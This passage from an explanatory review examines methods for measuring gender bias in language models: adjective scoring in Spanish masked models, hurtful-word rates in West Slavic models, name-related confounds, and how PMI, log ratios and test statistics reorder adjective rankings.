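Before lemmatization, the lists for the boy and the girl share only "genial", "espectacular" and "impresionante", which have the same form for both genders. After lemmatization, they share eight of their ten adjectives. Only "perfecto" (perfect) and "bueno" (good) remain unique to the boy, and "hermosa" (beautiful) and "maravillosa" (marvellous) to the girl. The lemma "precioso" (gorgeous) is also more than five times as probable for the girl, a difference unrelated to gendered endings.

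Without lemmatization, a ranking by pointwise mutual information (PMI) would mostly reflect grammatical gender. The feminine forms "cansada" (tired) and "preciosa" (beautiful) would occur only with women and get the highest possible score, even if the model generated "cansado" for men just as often.

Researchers have found several ways around the problem of grammatical gender. *MarIA and BETO are sexist* compares categories of adjectives, and both forms of an adjective, such as "bonito" and "bonita" (pretty), belong in the same category. The template "Él es una persona [blank]" also avoids the problem because "persona" is always feminine, so a generous man is "una persona generosa". Separate results for the 12 pairs of sentences that use "persona" would be a useful check, but Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues don't give them.

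*Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (2024) describes a test in which a chat model picks 10 words from a fixed list to describe a person with a given name, age, gender and occupation. For French and Spanish, the list includes both the masculine and feminine forms of each adjective, so anyone comparing the choices has to match the forms afterwards. A fixed list also excludes any adjective the researchers didn't think of.

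In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) asked a generative model, Mistral-7B, to describe common nouns in ten languages with masculine and feminine nouns. They then translated the adjectives into English, which removed the gendered endings. A simple classifier guessed each noun's gender from the translated adjectives and was right 63% of the time for Spanish and 62% on average. Adjectives can therefore contain information about a noun's gender even without their endings. In Spanish, the model used "brave" and "dedicated" mostly for masculine nouns. If the nouns included words for people, such as "soldier", some of this would be due to ordinary gender stereotyping rather than grammar.

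Grammar causes more trouble for tests that use job titles. *On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender* (Biesialska, Solans and colleagues) tested a score that measures how strongly a model associates a job with men or women. In English, the score separated jobs held mostly by men from jobs held mostly by women. In Spanish, German and Polish, the scores for the two kinds of job largely overlapped, because the job title ("secretario" or "secretaria") gives the person's gender. The researchers replaced the jobs with economic sectors, such as fishing, whose names don't change with the worker's gender.

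### Three ways of sorting adjectives

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues sorted the adjectives under three schemes. The first has four categories, based on whether an adjective describes something visible and whether it is positive or negative. The second adapts psychologist Jerry Wiggins's 1979 taxonomy of personality traits. It classifies adjectives by whether they express acceptance or rejection of a person, and whether they concern love or status. For example, "kind" expresses acceptance and concerns love, while "inferior" expresses rejection and concerns status. This second scheme has no category for adjectives about the body.

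The third scheme uses supersenses, the classes of meaning from the studies of books and politicians. The researchers kept five of the 13: body, feeling, mind, behaviour and social. They dropped classes such as weather and motion, which rarely apply to people.

The researchers first sorted the words independently, then discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria, repeating the process until they reached what they call a high level of agreement, for which they give no figure. Human judgement should improve on the error-prone program used for English. But Spanish endings can reveal which gender a word was generated for. "Fuerte" (strong) has the same form for both genders, but "guapa" (good-looking) is feminine, so anyone sorting it could tell, unless the researchers had first changed it to "guapo".

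### A probability score and a rank score

The study has two deviation scores. Both measure a whole category, not a single adjective, and both use the other gender as the baseline. For each gender, the researchers first calculate:

probability score = (1/N) × Σ p(w)

rank score = (1/N) × Σ points(w)

The sums cover every proposed word w in the category, across all 96 sentences. N is the number of adjectives in the category. The final result is the men's score minus the women's, which the paper calls the Bias Probability Index for probability and the Bias Rank Index for rank. A positive number means the category leans towards men, and a negative number means it leans towards women.

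In the article's text, the first proposal gets 10 points, the second 9, and so on down to 1. The printed formula gives 10 − j points to the word in position j, so the first proposal gets 9 and the tenth gets 0. The text is probably right. *Exploring gender bias in Spanish deep learning models* (Garrido-Muñoz, Montejo-Ráez and Martínez-Santiago, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the method, gives 5 points to the first of five proposals. The formula would also give the first proposal 10 points if the program counted positions from 0, as programs often do.

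The article prints the smaller MarIA's words for "El maestro es el más [blank]" and "La maestra es la más [blank]", which both translate as "The teacher is the most [blank]":

| Points | Male teacher | Probability | Female teacher | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | sabio (wise) | 0.316 | importante (important) | 0.060 |
| 9 | grande (big) | 0.130 | grande (big) | 0.054 |
| 8 | fuerte (strong) | 0.094 | inteligente (intelligent) | 0.040 |
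| 7 | inteligente (intelligent) | 0.041 | bonita (pretty) | 0.037 |
| 6 | importante (important) | 0.039 | guapa (good-looking) | 0.035 |
| 5 | listo (clever) | 0.029 | bella (lovely) | 0.035 |
| 4 | duro (tough) | 0.013 | sabia (wise) | 0.033 |
| 3 | exigente (demanding) | 0.010 | fuerte (strong) | 0.024 |
| 2 | fiel (loyal) | 0.010 | mala (bad) | 0.023 |
| 1 | maestro (teacher) | 0.009 | hermosa (beautiful) | 0.022 |

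Four of the woman's words are about looks, and none of the man's are. This table adds up some of the entries before any division by N:

| Words | Probability, man | Probability, woman | Points, man | Points, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretty, good-looking, lovely, beautiful | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 19 |
| wise | 0.32 | 0.03 | 10 | 4 |
| big, strong | 0.22 | 0.08 | 17 | 12 |
| All ten | 0.69 | 0.36 | 55 | 55 |

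Every list has 55 points, so the rank score gives the man's and the woman's words the same total weight. The probability score gives the man's list almost twice as much weight as the woman's. If words about looks made up a fifth of each list's total probability, they would score 0.14 for the man and 0.07 for the woman, and the category would lean towards men.

Probability, unlike rank, reflects how strongly the model prefers a word. "Wise" is nearly ten times as probable for the man as for the woman and alone accounts for almost half of his total, but its rank drops only from first to seventh. Part of that difference may come from the nouns, since "maestro" can also mean a master of an art or craft, while "maestra" usually means a schoolteacher.

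How the adjectives are sorted can also change the result. Tsvetkov and colleagues gave "muscular" and "athletic" as examples of body adjectives, so a reader could reasonably put "big" and "strong" in the same class. The probabilities of the body adjectives would then add up to 0.22 for the man and 0.21 for the woman, and the class would lean slightly towards men. By rank, it would still lean towards women, with 31 points against 17.

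The two lists also end at different probabilities, 0.009 for the man's tenth word and 0.022 for the woman's. "Demanding" is on his list with a probability of 0.010, but it could be twice as probable for her and still not appear on hers.

### Dividing by the number of adjectives

The article defines N as the total number of adjectives generated in a category, but doesn't specify whether to count adjectives for men and women separately or together. This choice can reverse the result.

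In their conclusion, Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues list the first eight words that the smaller MarIA model predicts for "El chico es el más [blank]" and "La chica es la más [blank]" ("The boy/girl is the most [blank]"). All eight words for the girl are about the body: guapa, sexy, bonita, bella, linda, fea (ugly), hermosa and mona (cute). By the researchers' count, four of the eight words for the boy are about the body: guapo (first), sexy (third), bonito (fourth) and lindo (eighth).

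| | Boy | Girl | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body adjectives | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Their rank points | 28 | 52 | −24 |
| Points divided by that gender's count | 7.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Points divided by the pooled count of 12 | 2.3 | 4.3 | −2.0 |

With separate counts, the researchers' example of bias towards women's bodies would show a slight bias towards men, because the score would be an average. It would reflect how high the body adjectives rank but not how many there are. A list of ten body adjectives averages 5.5 points, while a list with only one, in first place, averages 10.

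The pooled count keeps both the number of adjectives and their positions, and is better suited to the study's question. But the confusion over 10 or 9 points affects its result. Under separate counts, taking one point from every adjective lowers both averages by exactly one, so the difference stays the same. Under the pooled count, the gender with more adjectives loses more, and in this example the difference would shrink from −2.0 to −1.7.

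### Results for the 20 models

The body category leaned towards women in all 20 models by rank and in 19 by probability. The lean was strong in BETO, MarIA and most of the others, and slight in some versions of BERTIN.

The direction of this result doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers divided the scores. They also charted each category's share of the adjectives for the smaller MarIA, BETO and one version of BERTIN, and all three generated more body adjectives for women. But the study reports no significance tests, even though it defines a biased model as one with significant differences between male and female sentences. The agreement among 20 models is also weaker evidence because seven are versions of BERTIN and several others are smaller versions of multilingual BERT.

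The finding for behaviour adjectives is weaker. Their probability score was much higher for men in 11 models and much higher for women in four. Even if all the models were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Social adjectives leaned slightly towards men, and feeling adjectives were balanced in most models.

Much as in the body category, visible and positive adjectives leaned strongly towards women, especially in BETO and ELECTRICIDAD. Negative adjectives for things that can't be seen leaned mostly towards men. Positive ones varied by model, leaning towards men in BETO and towards women in ALBERTI. Under the scheme based on Wiggins, some models linked men with status and women with love, but the researchers found no general pattern and considered the scheme of little use.

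The politicians study found no significant gender difference in the body class in English. The Spanish templates may explain some of the contrast, because they prompt for a description in a full sentence and use subjects such as "girl" and "boy", which are more likely than a politician's name to lead to a comment on looks. Stańczak and colleagues also compared only the 100 adjectives that differed most by gender, while Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues scored every adjective they could sort into a category.

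### Spanish generative models

In all the Spanish sentences the blank comes at the end, so a model that writes from left to right could complete them too. *From Body to Mind* (Garrido-Munoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Raez, 2026) extended the research to 20 public generative models for Spanish, with 760 million to 11 billion parameters. Even the smallest is about twice the size of the larger MarIA. The researchers again used templates to obtain adjectives for men and women in neutral contexts, then sorted the adjectives by hand into body, behaviour, feeling and mind.

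The models described women disproportionately by physical and emotional attributes, and men more often by behaviour and mental traits. The researchers write that this echoes the findings for masked models. The results are similar for the body and, less clearly, for behaviour. But in the masked models, adjectives about feeling were mostly balanced between men and women, and the 2023 discussion of the supersense results doesn't mention any pattern for mind.

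The 2026 study also examined whether larger models show stronger gender bias. Small models can be misleading in such a comparison. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) examined stories in several languages, including Spanish, and found that models with 8 billion parameters used more words about caring for and connecting with others in stories about female characters. One of these models also used more words about initiative and independence for male characters, especially in Spanish and Japanese. A model with 1 billion parameters showed almost no difference, but it used a much smaller range of words and fell back on generic plots, so it had few ways to express a stereotype.

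### Hurtful words in Czech, Polish and Slovak

West Slavic adjectives also agree in gender with the person they describe. *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models* (Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2023) tested the masked models Czert for Czech, SlovakBERT for Slovak and PolBERT for Polish. It measured how many of the words a model proposes are hurtful. It didn't sort adjectives by meaning, so its results can't confirm or contradict the Spanish finding about the body.

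The researchers used 923 templates. They translated 750 from an earlier Scandinavian study with Google Translate, and a native speaker checked the translations. They wrote the other 173, with male, female, neutral and non-binary subjects. One Czech template is "Ta žena je [blank]" (the woman is [blank]).

The researchers first tried multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, but many of the models' answers were useless. For the Czech example, multilingual BERT's first three answers were the fragments "p", "sv" and "ud". Other studies that use one multilingual model to compare many languages could have the same problem. Filtering for adjectives removes such fragments, but it can leave very few words to analyse.

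For the three single-language models, Martinková and colleagues calculated the HONEST score, the share of a model's proposals that appear in HurtLex, a lexicon of hurtful words. They used generation cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 words per template. These are the shares for the lowest and highest cutoffs:

| Model | Templates | Top 5, men | Top 5, women | Top 20, men | Top 20, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
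| Czert | Own | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| Czert | Translated | 12.1% | 11.5% | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| SlovakBERT | Own | 4.4% | 4.1% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| SlovakBERT | Translated | 10.6% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| PolBERT | Own | 1.9% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| PolBERT | Translated | 10.0% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 10.3% |

The Czech and Slovak models generated more hurtful words for men, many of them about violence, death or sickness, while the Polish model generated more for women. The paper's abstract reports more hurtful words for men in all three languages, but its conclusion and figures contradict this for Polish.

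The Polish difference is also fragile. With the researchers' own templates, it falls from 3.3 percentage points at five words per template to 0.4 at twenty. If each of the four kinds of subject had a quarter of the 173 templates, a 3.3-point difference would amount to about seven words. In Slovak, the gap for the same templates grows from 0.3 points at five words to 3.9 at twenty.

The non-binary subjects had the lowest scores in Slovak and Polish, but in Czech they had the highest of all, 5.3% at five words per template. The researchers suggest that the models with low scores are influenced mainly by the word "person" and very little by "non-binary". Grammar may also contribute. The Czech examples use different nouns for "person", the feminine "osoba" for non-binary subjects and the masculine "člověk" for neutral ones. The model therefore has to use feminine adjectives for one and masculine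 adjectives for the other, although both nouns can refer to a man or a woman.

Martinková and colleagues also counted proposals with high ratings for pleasantness, intensity or dominance. The shares for men and women differed by at most about one percentage point, which the researchers interpreted as no bias on these measures.

The quality of the lexicon limits what the HONEST scores can show. HurtLex is an automatic translation, and a native speaker recognized only 2,231 of its 3,015 Czech entries as correct Czech words. Gender agreement could also distort the comparison. Dictionaries list Czech, Polish and Slovak adjectives in the masculine, so a lexicon may contain "mrtvý" (dead) but not the feminine "mrtvá". Unless a program first converts the models' adjectives to their dictionary form, it could count the word as hurtful for a man and miss it for a woman. The paper's description of the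 score doesn't include this step. If the researchers left it out, some of the apparent hostility towards men in Czech and Slovak could come from word endings.

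## What a name carries besides gender

Word endings can make a model look more hostile to men than it is. Names can mislead too, because the men and women on a list usually differ in more than gender. The men may be better known on average, or come from different countries than the women. If the model's adjectives depend on fame or nationality, that effect will appear in the comparison as a difference between men and women.

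### How a mix of countries creates a gendered adjective

Suppose a list has 1,000 male and 1,000 female politicians, all either American or Swedish, and the model does not use gender. It generates "American" for half of the Americans and, by mistake, for 5% of the Swedes.

| Country | Men | Men described as "American" | Women | Women described as "American" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 600 | 300 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
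| Sweden | 400 | 20 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 (32%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

Men and women get the word equally often within each country, but over the whole list it is 2.3 times as common with men. If everyone receives the same number of adjectives, the word's PMI is +0.33 with men and −0.50 with women.

A reader who finds "American" among the men's adjectives can guess that it reflects the politicians' nationalities. But "corrupt" or "modest" can appear there for the same reason, if the model uses the word more for one country's politicians, and the reader couldn't tell from the ranked list. Adding more names in the same national proportions doesn't help. With 100,000 men and 100,000 women, the percentages would stay the same and a significance test would only give a smaller p-value.

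"American" and "Filipino" are among the top words for men in the English politicians study. Stańczak and colleagues acknowledge that names often carry information about country of origin and ethnic background. Their checks on fame, nationality and age covered only negativity, so the checks can't rule out that this information may have influenced individual adjectives.

Era can have the same effect. Few women held political office before the twentieth century, so the men on a list that goes back far enough are more likely to be dead, and a model may generate "dead" more often for men for that reason alone. Similarly, "green" could become associated with women if they belong to green parties more often, and "military" with men if more of them were generals before they took office.

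### Famous namesakes

Language models can also associate a first name with a particular person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave generative models a text that ended in a first name and looked at the next word. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 99%. After "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was still 34%, although Donald is a common name and the sentence has nothing to do with politics.

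For other names, the prediction depended more on the context. For Elizabeth, the model's top prediction was "Warren" (90%) in the news sentence but a comma (5%) after the name alone. Predictions also depended on the training text. Given only a first name, the largest GPT-2, trained on web pages, produced the matching surname for 51% of a set of people prominent in American news. An earlier GPT model trained on fiction did so for none of them. The large version of XLNet, a model also in the politicians study, did so for 11%.

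Shwartz and colleagues then had the models continue "[name] is a" 50 times for each name and trained a simple classifier to tell two names of the same gender apart from the continuations. The average score for the largest GPT-2 was 0.55, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, so most names were nearly interchangeable. Bernie scored 0.97, Donald 0.92 and Hillary 0.87. The continuations for Donald and Hillary were also more negative than average, but those for Alice were the most negative of all, so fame can't explain every unusual result.

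The evidence for masked models comes from versions of RoBERTa trained to answer questions about short texts. The researchers tested them on 26 templates with slots for two people of the same gender. Swapping the two names should not affect which slot the model picks, but it changed the answer in 16% of cases for the base version and 10% for the large one. When one of the names was Hillary, the large version's answer changed 35% of the time. Another large RoBERTa, trained on puzzles that use names generically, changed its answer in only 2.5% of cases. The effect therefore depends on what a model has learned to do with names, and a masked model without this extra training may behave differently.

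These swaps never changed anyone's gender, so a few famous names could make two short lists differ even if the model ignored gender. With 20 names per gender, a name like Donald or Hillary could affect the result a good deal. Such names have little influence on the total in a test such as DisCo, which uses many first names.

The full names in the politicians study are meant to refer to real people, so a model is working as intended when it describes Donald Trump using what it has learned about him. But differences between the careers of the men and women on the list then become part of the measured gender difference. The model may also apply some of Trump's adjectives to a little-known councillor called Donald.

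### Rare names and split names

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted 3,757 American first names in copies or reconstructions of the text that four models had trained on. They gave each name the gender and ethnic group with which it is most often associated. These are the median counts in English Wikipedia and the shares of names that BERT's tokenizer keeps whole:

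| Names | Wikipedia count, men | Wikipedia count, women | Single token, men | Single token, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 28,455 | 5,968 | 62% | 31% |
| Black | 21,857 | 1,566 | 56% | 8% |
| Hispanic | 8,384 | 3,372 | 33% | 12% |
| Asian | 10,102 | 5,660 | 33% | 22% |

In every group, women's names are rarer than men's, and BERT splits them into subwords more often. Using more names would not remove this difference, because it applies to the groups as a whole.

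Wolfe and Caliskan also compared BERT's vectors for names with its vectors for words about careers and families. The more common a woman's name was, the more closely BERT associated it with family (rank correlation −0.55). A test that uses common women's names could therefore make BERT look more stereotyped than one that uses rare names. The correlation was weaker in XLNet (−0.33) and close to zero in GPT-2 and T5.

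They also reported that BERT associated rarer names from ethnic minorities with unpleasant words. The correlation was 0.49 with one set of pleasant and unpleasant words but −0.02 with a shorter set, so the finding is much less certain than the paper's summary suggests.

In a third test, the researchers replaced "Taylor" with each of the other names in 1,000 Reddit sentences. The vectors of rare names changed less from one sentence to the next, which suggests that the models take less account of their context. Wolfe and Caliskan attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few sentences they had seen them in. But this explanation relied on a separate measurement of how far a name's vector moves from its starting point as it passes through the layers. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported an error in the code for that measurement.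 After the correction, the measurement showed no significant correlation with a name's frequency. The counts and the bias results don't depend on it, but it was the main evidence for the "overfitting" in the original paper's title.

### Ethnicity and token count together

Ethnicity, gender and token count are related, so a difference between two groups of names could come from any of them. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) separated them by sorting 686 American first names into 24 groups, one for each combination of four ethnicities, two genders and three lengths (one, two or three tokens). Most groups had 30 names, but the group of three-token Asian men's names had only seven.

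Researchers trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations, then put each name into the questions and recorded which wrong answers the model chose. With the name Nichelle, the model chose wrong answers containing the word "violent" 183 times out of 5,457, or about 3%. Calculating this rate for 736 words gave each name a profile of 736 rates.

To compare two groups, An and Rudinger averaged the profiles of three random names from each and assigned every name to the closer average. If the model treated the groups alike, about half of the assignments would be right. In nearly all the comparisons, close to 100% were right. Single-token names of Black women and White women were perfectly separable, although gender and token count were the same. Many groups that differed only in token count were also perfectly separable. Gender mattered in most comparisons too, but single-token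 names of Asian men and Asian women were an exception.

This is strong evidence that BERT responds to all three attributes, but it is little evidence of how strongly, because a tiny difference that recurs in every name can produce perfect separation. The design also doesn't control for frequency. Common names are more likely to be single tokens, so some of the apparent effect of token count may be an effect of frequency. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were in the same direction but weaker.

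An and Rudinger tried to remove the differences by training BERT on 16 times as many questions, with names spread evenly across the groups. This barely reduced them, which suggests that the model had acquired most of the associations before it learned to answer questions.

For a list of politicians, the number of tokens in the full name would need the same attention. A model could treat the five tokens of "Narendra Modi" differently from a two-token name. If women's names are longer on average, the effect of length would then be included in women's deviation scores.

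### Matching men with women

The most direct remedy is to compare men and women who are alike in other respects. In the example with American and Swedish politicians, a researcher could keep 200 men and 200 women from the United States and 400 of each from Sweden. "American" would then come up for 120 of the 600 men and 120 of the 600 women, and its PMI would be zero for both. This leaves out 800 of the 2,000 people. Weighting the two countries equally instead would keep everyone, and the weighted rate of "American" would be 27.5% for both genders.

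People become hard to match on several attributes at once. Combining 150 countries, eight birth decades, five levels of office and four token counts gives 24,000 possible types of politician. The English data contain 44,703 women, an average of fewer than two per type. There are more than four men for every woman, which makes it easier to match the women, but many women in small countries would still have no match. Matching on token counts must also be redone for each model, because BERT keeps "Nancy" whole while RoBERTa splits it into "N" and "ancy".

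Matching also changes what the comparison measures. If voters or parties keep women out of high office, comparing only men and women of equal rank removes a real difference between their careers. This helps isolate gender, because it would show how a model describes similar politicians, while an unmatched comparison shows how it describes existing politicians, including any differences in rank.

A cheaper option is to match on one attribute at a time and estimate the rest statistically. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small generative models which of two first names best fitted a sentence such as "[blank] is filling out taxes for 2025". Half of the pairs had the same gender but came from different decades, and half came from the same decade but differed in gender. The researchers then estimated the effects of four attributes together from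 60,000 answers per model:

| Model | Male | Older | Popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −0.44 | +0.64 | +0.58 | +0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.49 | +0.32 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Llama | −0.25 | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.58 | +0.34 | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral | −0.79 | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.11 |

The numbers are changes in log-odds, and a positive number means that the model favoured names with that attribute. Mistral's −0.79 means that its odds of choosing a name were 2.2 times lower if the name was male. Every model favoured women's names even after this adjustment. If the four scales are comparable, gender had the largest effect in four models, but age and popularity both mattered more in Phi-3.5 Mini. Anyone who compared names in that model without accounting for age and popularity could easily mistake their effects for an effect of gender.

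Bhetwal and colleagues found no relationship between a name's token count and how often the models chose it. This doesn't contradict An and Rudinger's result for BERT, since the models and the task were different. Bhetwal and colleagues also drew their names from the 500 most popular for each gender in each decade, and probably few of those names were split into many tokens.

### Changing only the first name

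A researcher can also avoid matching by changing only the first name, so that "Anna Berg" becomes "Peter Berg". The shared surname then gives the same hints about country and ethnicity. But the new first name can still differ in popularity, age and token count, and a famous surname may affect the model's output more than the first name does. A model given "Thomas Merkel" may well still use what it learned about Angela Merkel. In languages such as Czech and Russian, many surnames have a feminine form, so changing only the first name would produce an ungrammatical combination.

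Swapping names also replaces real people with invented ones. A fair model should usually treat two names alike when they belong to invented characters, but often not when they belong to real people. An and Rudinger give the example of asking when Adam Smith and Bessie Smith were born, where the correct answers are 1723 and 1894. Similarly, different adjectives for a real politician and an invented namesake may only reflect information the model learned about the politician.

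Using many ordinary first names, as DisCo does, makes one famous person less likely to determine the result. But it doesn't correct the systematic gaps in frequency and token count that Wolfe and Caliskan found, so the names still need to be balanced for both.

### Pronouns and nouns instead of names

The pronouns "he" and "she" aren't associated with a particular country or famous person, as a name can be. Nouns such as "brother" and "sister" also avoid most of a name's associations, though they have other meanings of their own. Neither pronouns nor these nouns can show how a model describes real politicians. There are also far fewer of them than there are names, so the peculiarities of each word affect the results more.

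Names and nouns also give different results. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) reports BERT's scores on a test that compares the vectors of male and female items, where zero means no difference. For careers and families, names scored 0.48 and gendered terms only 0.11, which was not significant. For science and the arts, names scored lower than gendered terms, at 0.40 against 0.64. Neither type of word consistently showed more bias in these scores, though Yarrabelly and colleagues consider the test erratic.

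In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) compared names and pronouns directly in a hiring experiment. They gave generative models 120 real, anonymous résumés and asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. One version of the experiment used 25 popular men's names and 25 popular women's names, such as Jacob and Emily. The other used 25 gender-neutral names, such as Jordan and Casey, each followed by "(he/him)", "(she/her)" or "(they/them)". In the second version, a difference between the answers for "he" and "she" can't come from the names, because both groups have the same ones.

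The two versions mostly agreed on the direction of the gender differences, though GPT-4 was tested only on the names with pronouns, to save money. The models tended to rate women as more qualified and hire them more often, but those other than GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less pay. The pay gap averaged under three cents on the dollar across all industries. Because the two versions mostly agreed, the pattern with gendered names is unlikely to come entirely from what those names suggest besides gender.

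The gender differences depended on whether pronouns or names indicated gender. In the smallest LLaMA 2 model and in Mistral, the pay difference was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. In hiring, with the basic instructions, Gemini's decisions differed significantly by gender with pronouns (p = 0.006) but not with names (p = 0.48), while GPT-3.5's differed significantly with names (p = 0.012) but not with pronouns (p = 0.26). The pronoun tests may include the "they/them" candidates, who have no counterpart among the gendered names, so the two sets of p-values may not be strictly comparable.

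The experiment can't establish that an explicit pronoun is a stronger signal of gender than a name, because both may suggest other things about an applicant. The researchers took the gendered names from the most popular of the 2000s but the neutral ones from births since 1910, so the neutral list also includes Johnnie, Marion and Ollie, which may suggest older applicants. Pronouns on a résumé may also suggest an applicant's politics or generation. The models are old as well, since the paper is based on Gerszberg's 2024 thesis, and current ones may respond differently.

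The same design could work for adjectives, with a template such as "Jordan said she was [blank]" and its counterpart with "he". This would remove the differences between men's and women's names, but would bring back the full sentence that Stańczak and colleagues tried to avoid.

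## How the deviation measure and the cutoff change the ranking

Two researchers can run the same carefully matched names through the same model and still publish different lists of adjectives, because they score the adjectives differently or cut the lists at different points. An invented data set shows how large these effects can be. It has 800 men and 200 women, about the same ratio as in the politicians study, and the model proposes 20 adjectives for each name. The table shows how many names received each of four adjectives:

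| Adjective | Women (of 200) | Men (of 800) | Rate, women | Rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 180 | 640 | 90% | 80% |
| brave | 30 | 240 | 15% | 30% |
| beautiful | 60 | 40 | 30% | 5% |
| translucent | 3 | 0 | 1.5% | 0% |

### The same counts under different measures

The simplest measure subtracts the men's rate from the women's, which gives "beautiful" +25 percentage points and "brave" −15.

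The log ratio is the logarithm of the women's rate divided by the men's, so "beautiful" scores ln(30/5), or 1.79. The score for "translucent" is infinite because the men's rate is zero. Researchers often avoid this by smoothing, for example by adding 0.5 to the number of names with the adjective and 0.5 to the number without it. The comparison also includes two measures from earlier studies, pointwise mutual information (PMI) and DisCo's chi-squared statistic.

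Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, developed another measure to find the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. They add a prior, a set of imaginary observations that pulls the two groups' figures together. They then divide the log-odds ratio by its standard error, which estimates how much the ratio would vary by chance. Their version counts words in speeches, but the same formulas work for names. If a women have the adjective and b don't, and c men have it and d don't, then:

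δ = ln((a + α) / (b + β)) − ln((c + α) / (d + β))

SE = √(1/(a + α) + 1/(b + β) + 1/(c + α) + 1/(d + β))

z = δ / SE

Here α and β are the numbers of imaginary names with and without the adjective. Suppose the researcher adds 50 imaginary names to each gender and assigns each adjective to them at its overall rate. "Beautiful" has an overall rate of 10%, so α is 5 and β is 45. Then δ is ln(65/185) − ln(45/805), or 1.84. The standard error is 0.21, so z is 8.7.

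In this table, a positive score means a link with women, except that chi-squared has no direction and the PMI column for men has its own sign:

| Adjective | Difference (points) | Log ratio | Smoothed log ratio | PMI, women | PMI, men | Chi-squared | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +10 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.02 | 10.8 | +3.0 |
| brave | −15 | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.59 | +0.11 | 18.3 | −3.8 |
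| beautiful | +25 | +1.79 | +1.78 | +1.10 | −0.69 | 111.1 | +8.7 |
| translucent | +1.5 | infinite | +3.33 | +1.61 | minus infinity | 12.0 | +1.6 |

Ranking the adjectives by the size of their scores, whichever gender they lean towards, gives three different orders:

| Measure | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | beautiful | brave | good | translucent |
| Log ratio, smoothed or not | translucent | beautiful | brave | good |
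| PMI with the gender it leans towards | translucent | beautiful | brave | good |
| Chi-squared | beautiful | brave | translucent | good |
| z | beautiful | brave | good | translucent |

"Translucent" ranks first or last depending on the formula. Because men's PMI has a low ceiling, PMI also puts "brave" (0.11 with men) barely ahead of "good" (0.09 with women), although "brave" is twice as common with men and "good" is only 1.1 times as common with women.

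### Ratios favour rare words

A ratio can become very large when its denominator is very small, and only rare words have denominators that small. If the model had proposed "translucent" for one man, the word's smoothed log ratio would fall from 3.33 to 2.23. If it had proposed "beautiful" for one more man, that word's score would change by about 0.02.

The score for "translucent" also depends heavily on the smoothing. Adding 0.01 instead of 0.5 would raise it to 7.1. When the groups differ in size, smoothing can reverse the direction of a score. With 200 women and 800 men, an adjective that the model proposed once, for a man, would get a smoothed log ratio of +0.28, which links it with women, because 0.5 is a larger share of 200 than of 800. Adding amounts in proportion to group size (0.2 for women and 0.8 for men) prevents this.

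In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) found the same tendency to rank rare words high in real data. They took the labels that a program had given to a large collection of photographs and ranked them by how differently they occurred with the labels "man" and "woman". The 100 labels with the largest PMI gaps each occurred between 15 and 10,551 times, while the 100 with the largest differences in rates each occurred between 6,104 and 785,045 times. For women, labels such as "Treggings" and "Boho-chic" ranked high by PMI, while "Happiness" and "Fashion" ranked high by the difference in rates. Two of the measures they tried shared only 7 of their top 100 labels.

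Aka and colleagues recommend normalized PMI, which divides PMI by the negative logarithm of the probability that the word and the gender occur together. In the invented data, "beautiful" scores 0.39 with women and "translucent" 0.28, so the more common word now ranks higher. But they rank labels by the gap between the genders, and normalized PMI is −1 for a pair that never occurs. "Translucent", which never occurs with men, would have a gap of 1.28 and "beautiful" 0.61, so normalizing helps with rare words but doesn't solve the problem of words that never occur with one gender.

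Another common remedy is to drop words below a minimum count, but Monroe and colleagues point out that the words just above the minimum then often take the top places. If the minimum were three names, "translucent" would still come first.

### Differences favour common words

The difference in rates has the opposite weakness. A word that comes up for 1.5% of women can't have a difference of more than 1.5 percentage points in their favour, even if it never comes up for men. An adjective proposed for 8% of women and 1% of men would score 7 points, which is lower than the score for "good", although it is eight times as common for women.

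Chance differences are also larger for common words. In a sample of 200 women, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a rate of 50% and 0.9 points for a rate of 1.5%. Monroe and colleagues saw the result in Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000, where "to" was the most Democratic word and "the" the most Republican by difference in rates. By smoothed log-odds ratio, the top words included "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". "Bankruptcy" was connected to abortion because a Democratic senator wanted to stop clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to avoid fines, but few people would call it a defining word of the debate.

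Filtering for adjectives removes words like "the", but it doesn't remove the preference for common words. "Good", "new" and "old" would take their place.

### Test statistics favour large samples

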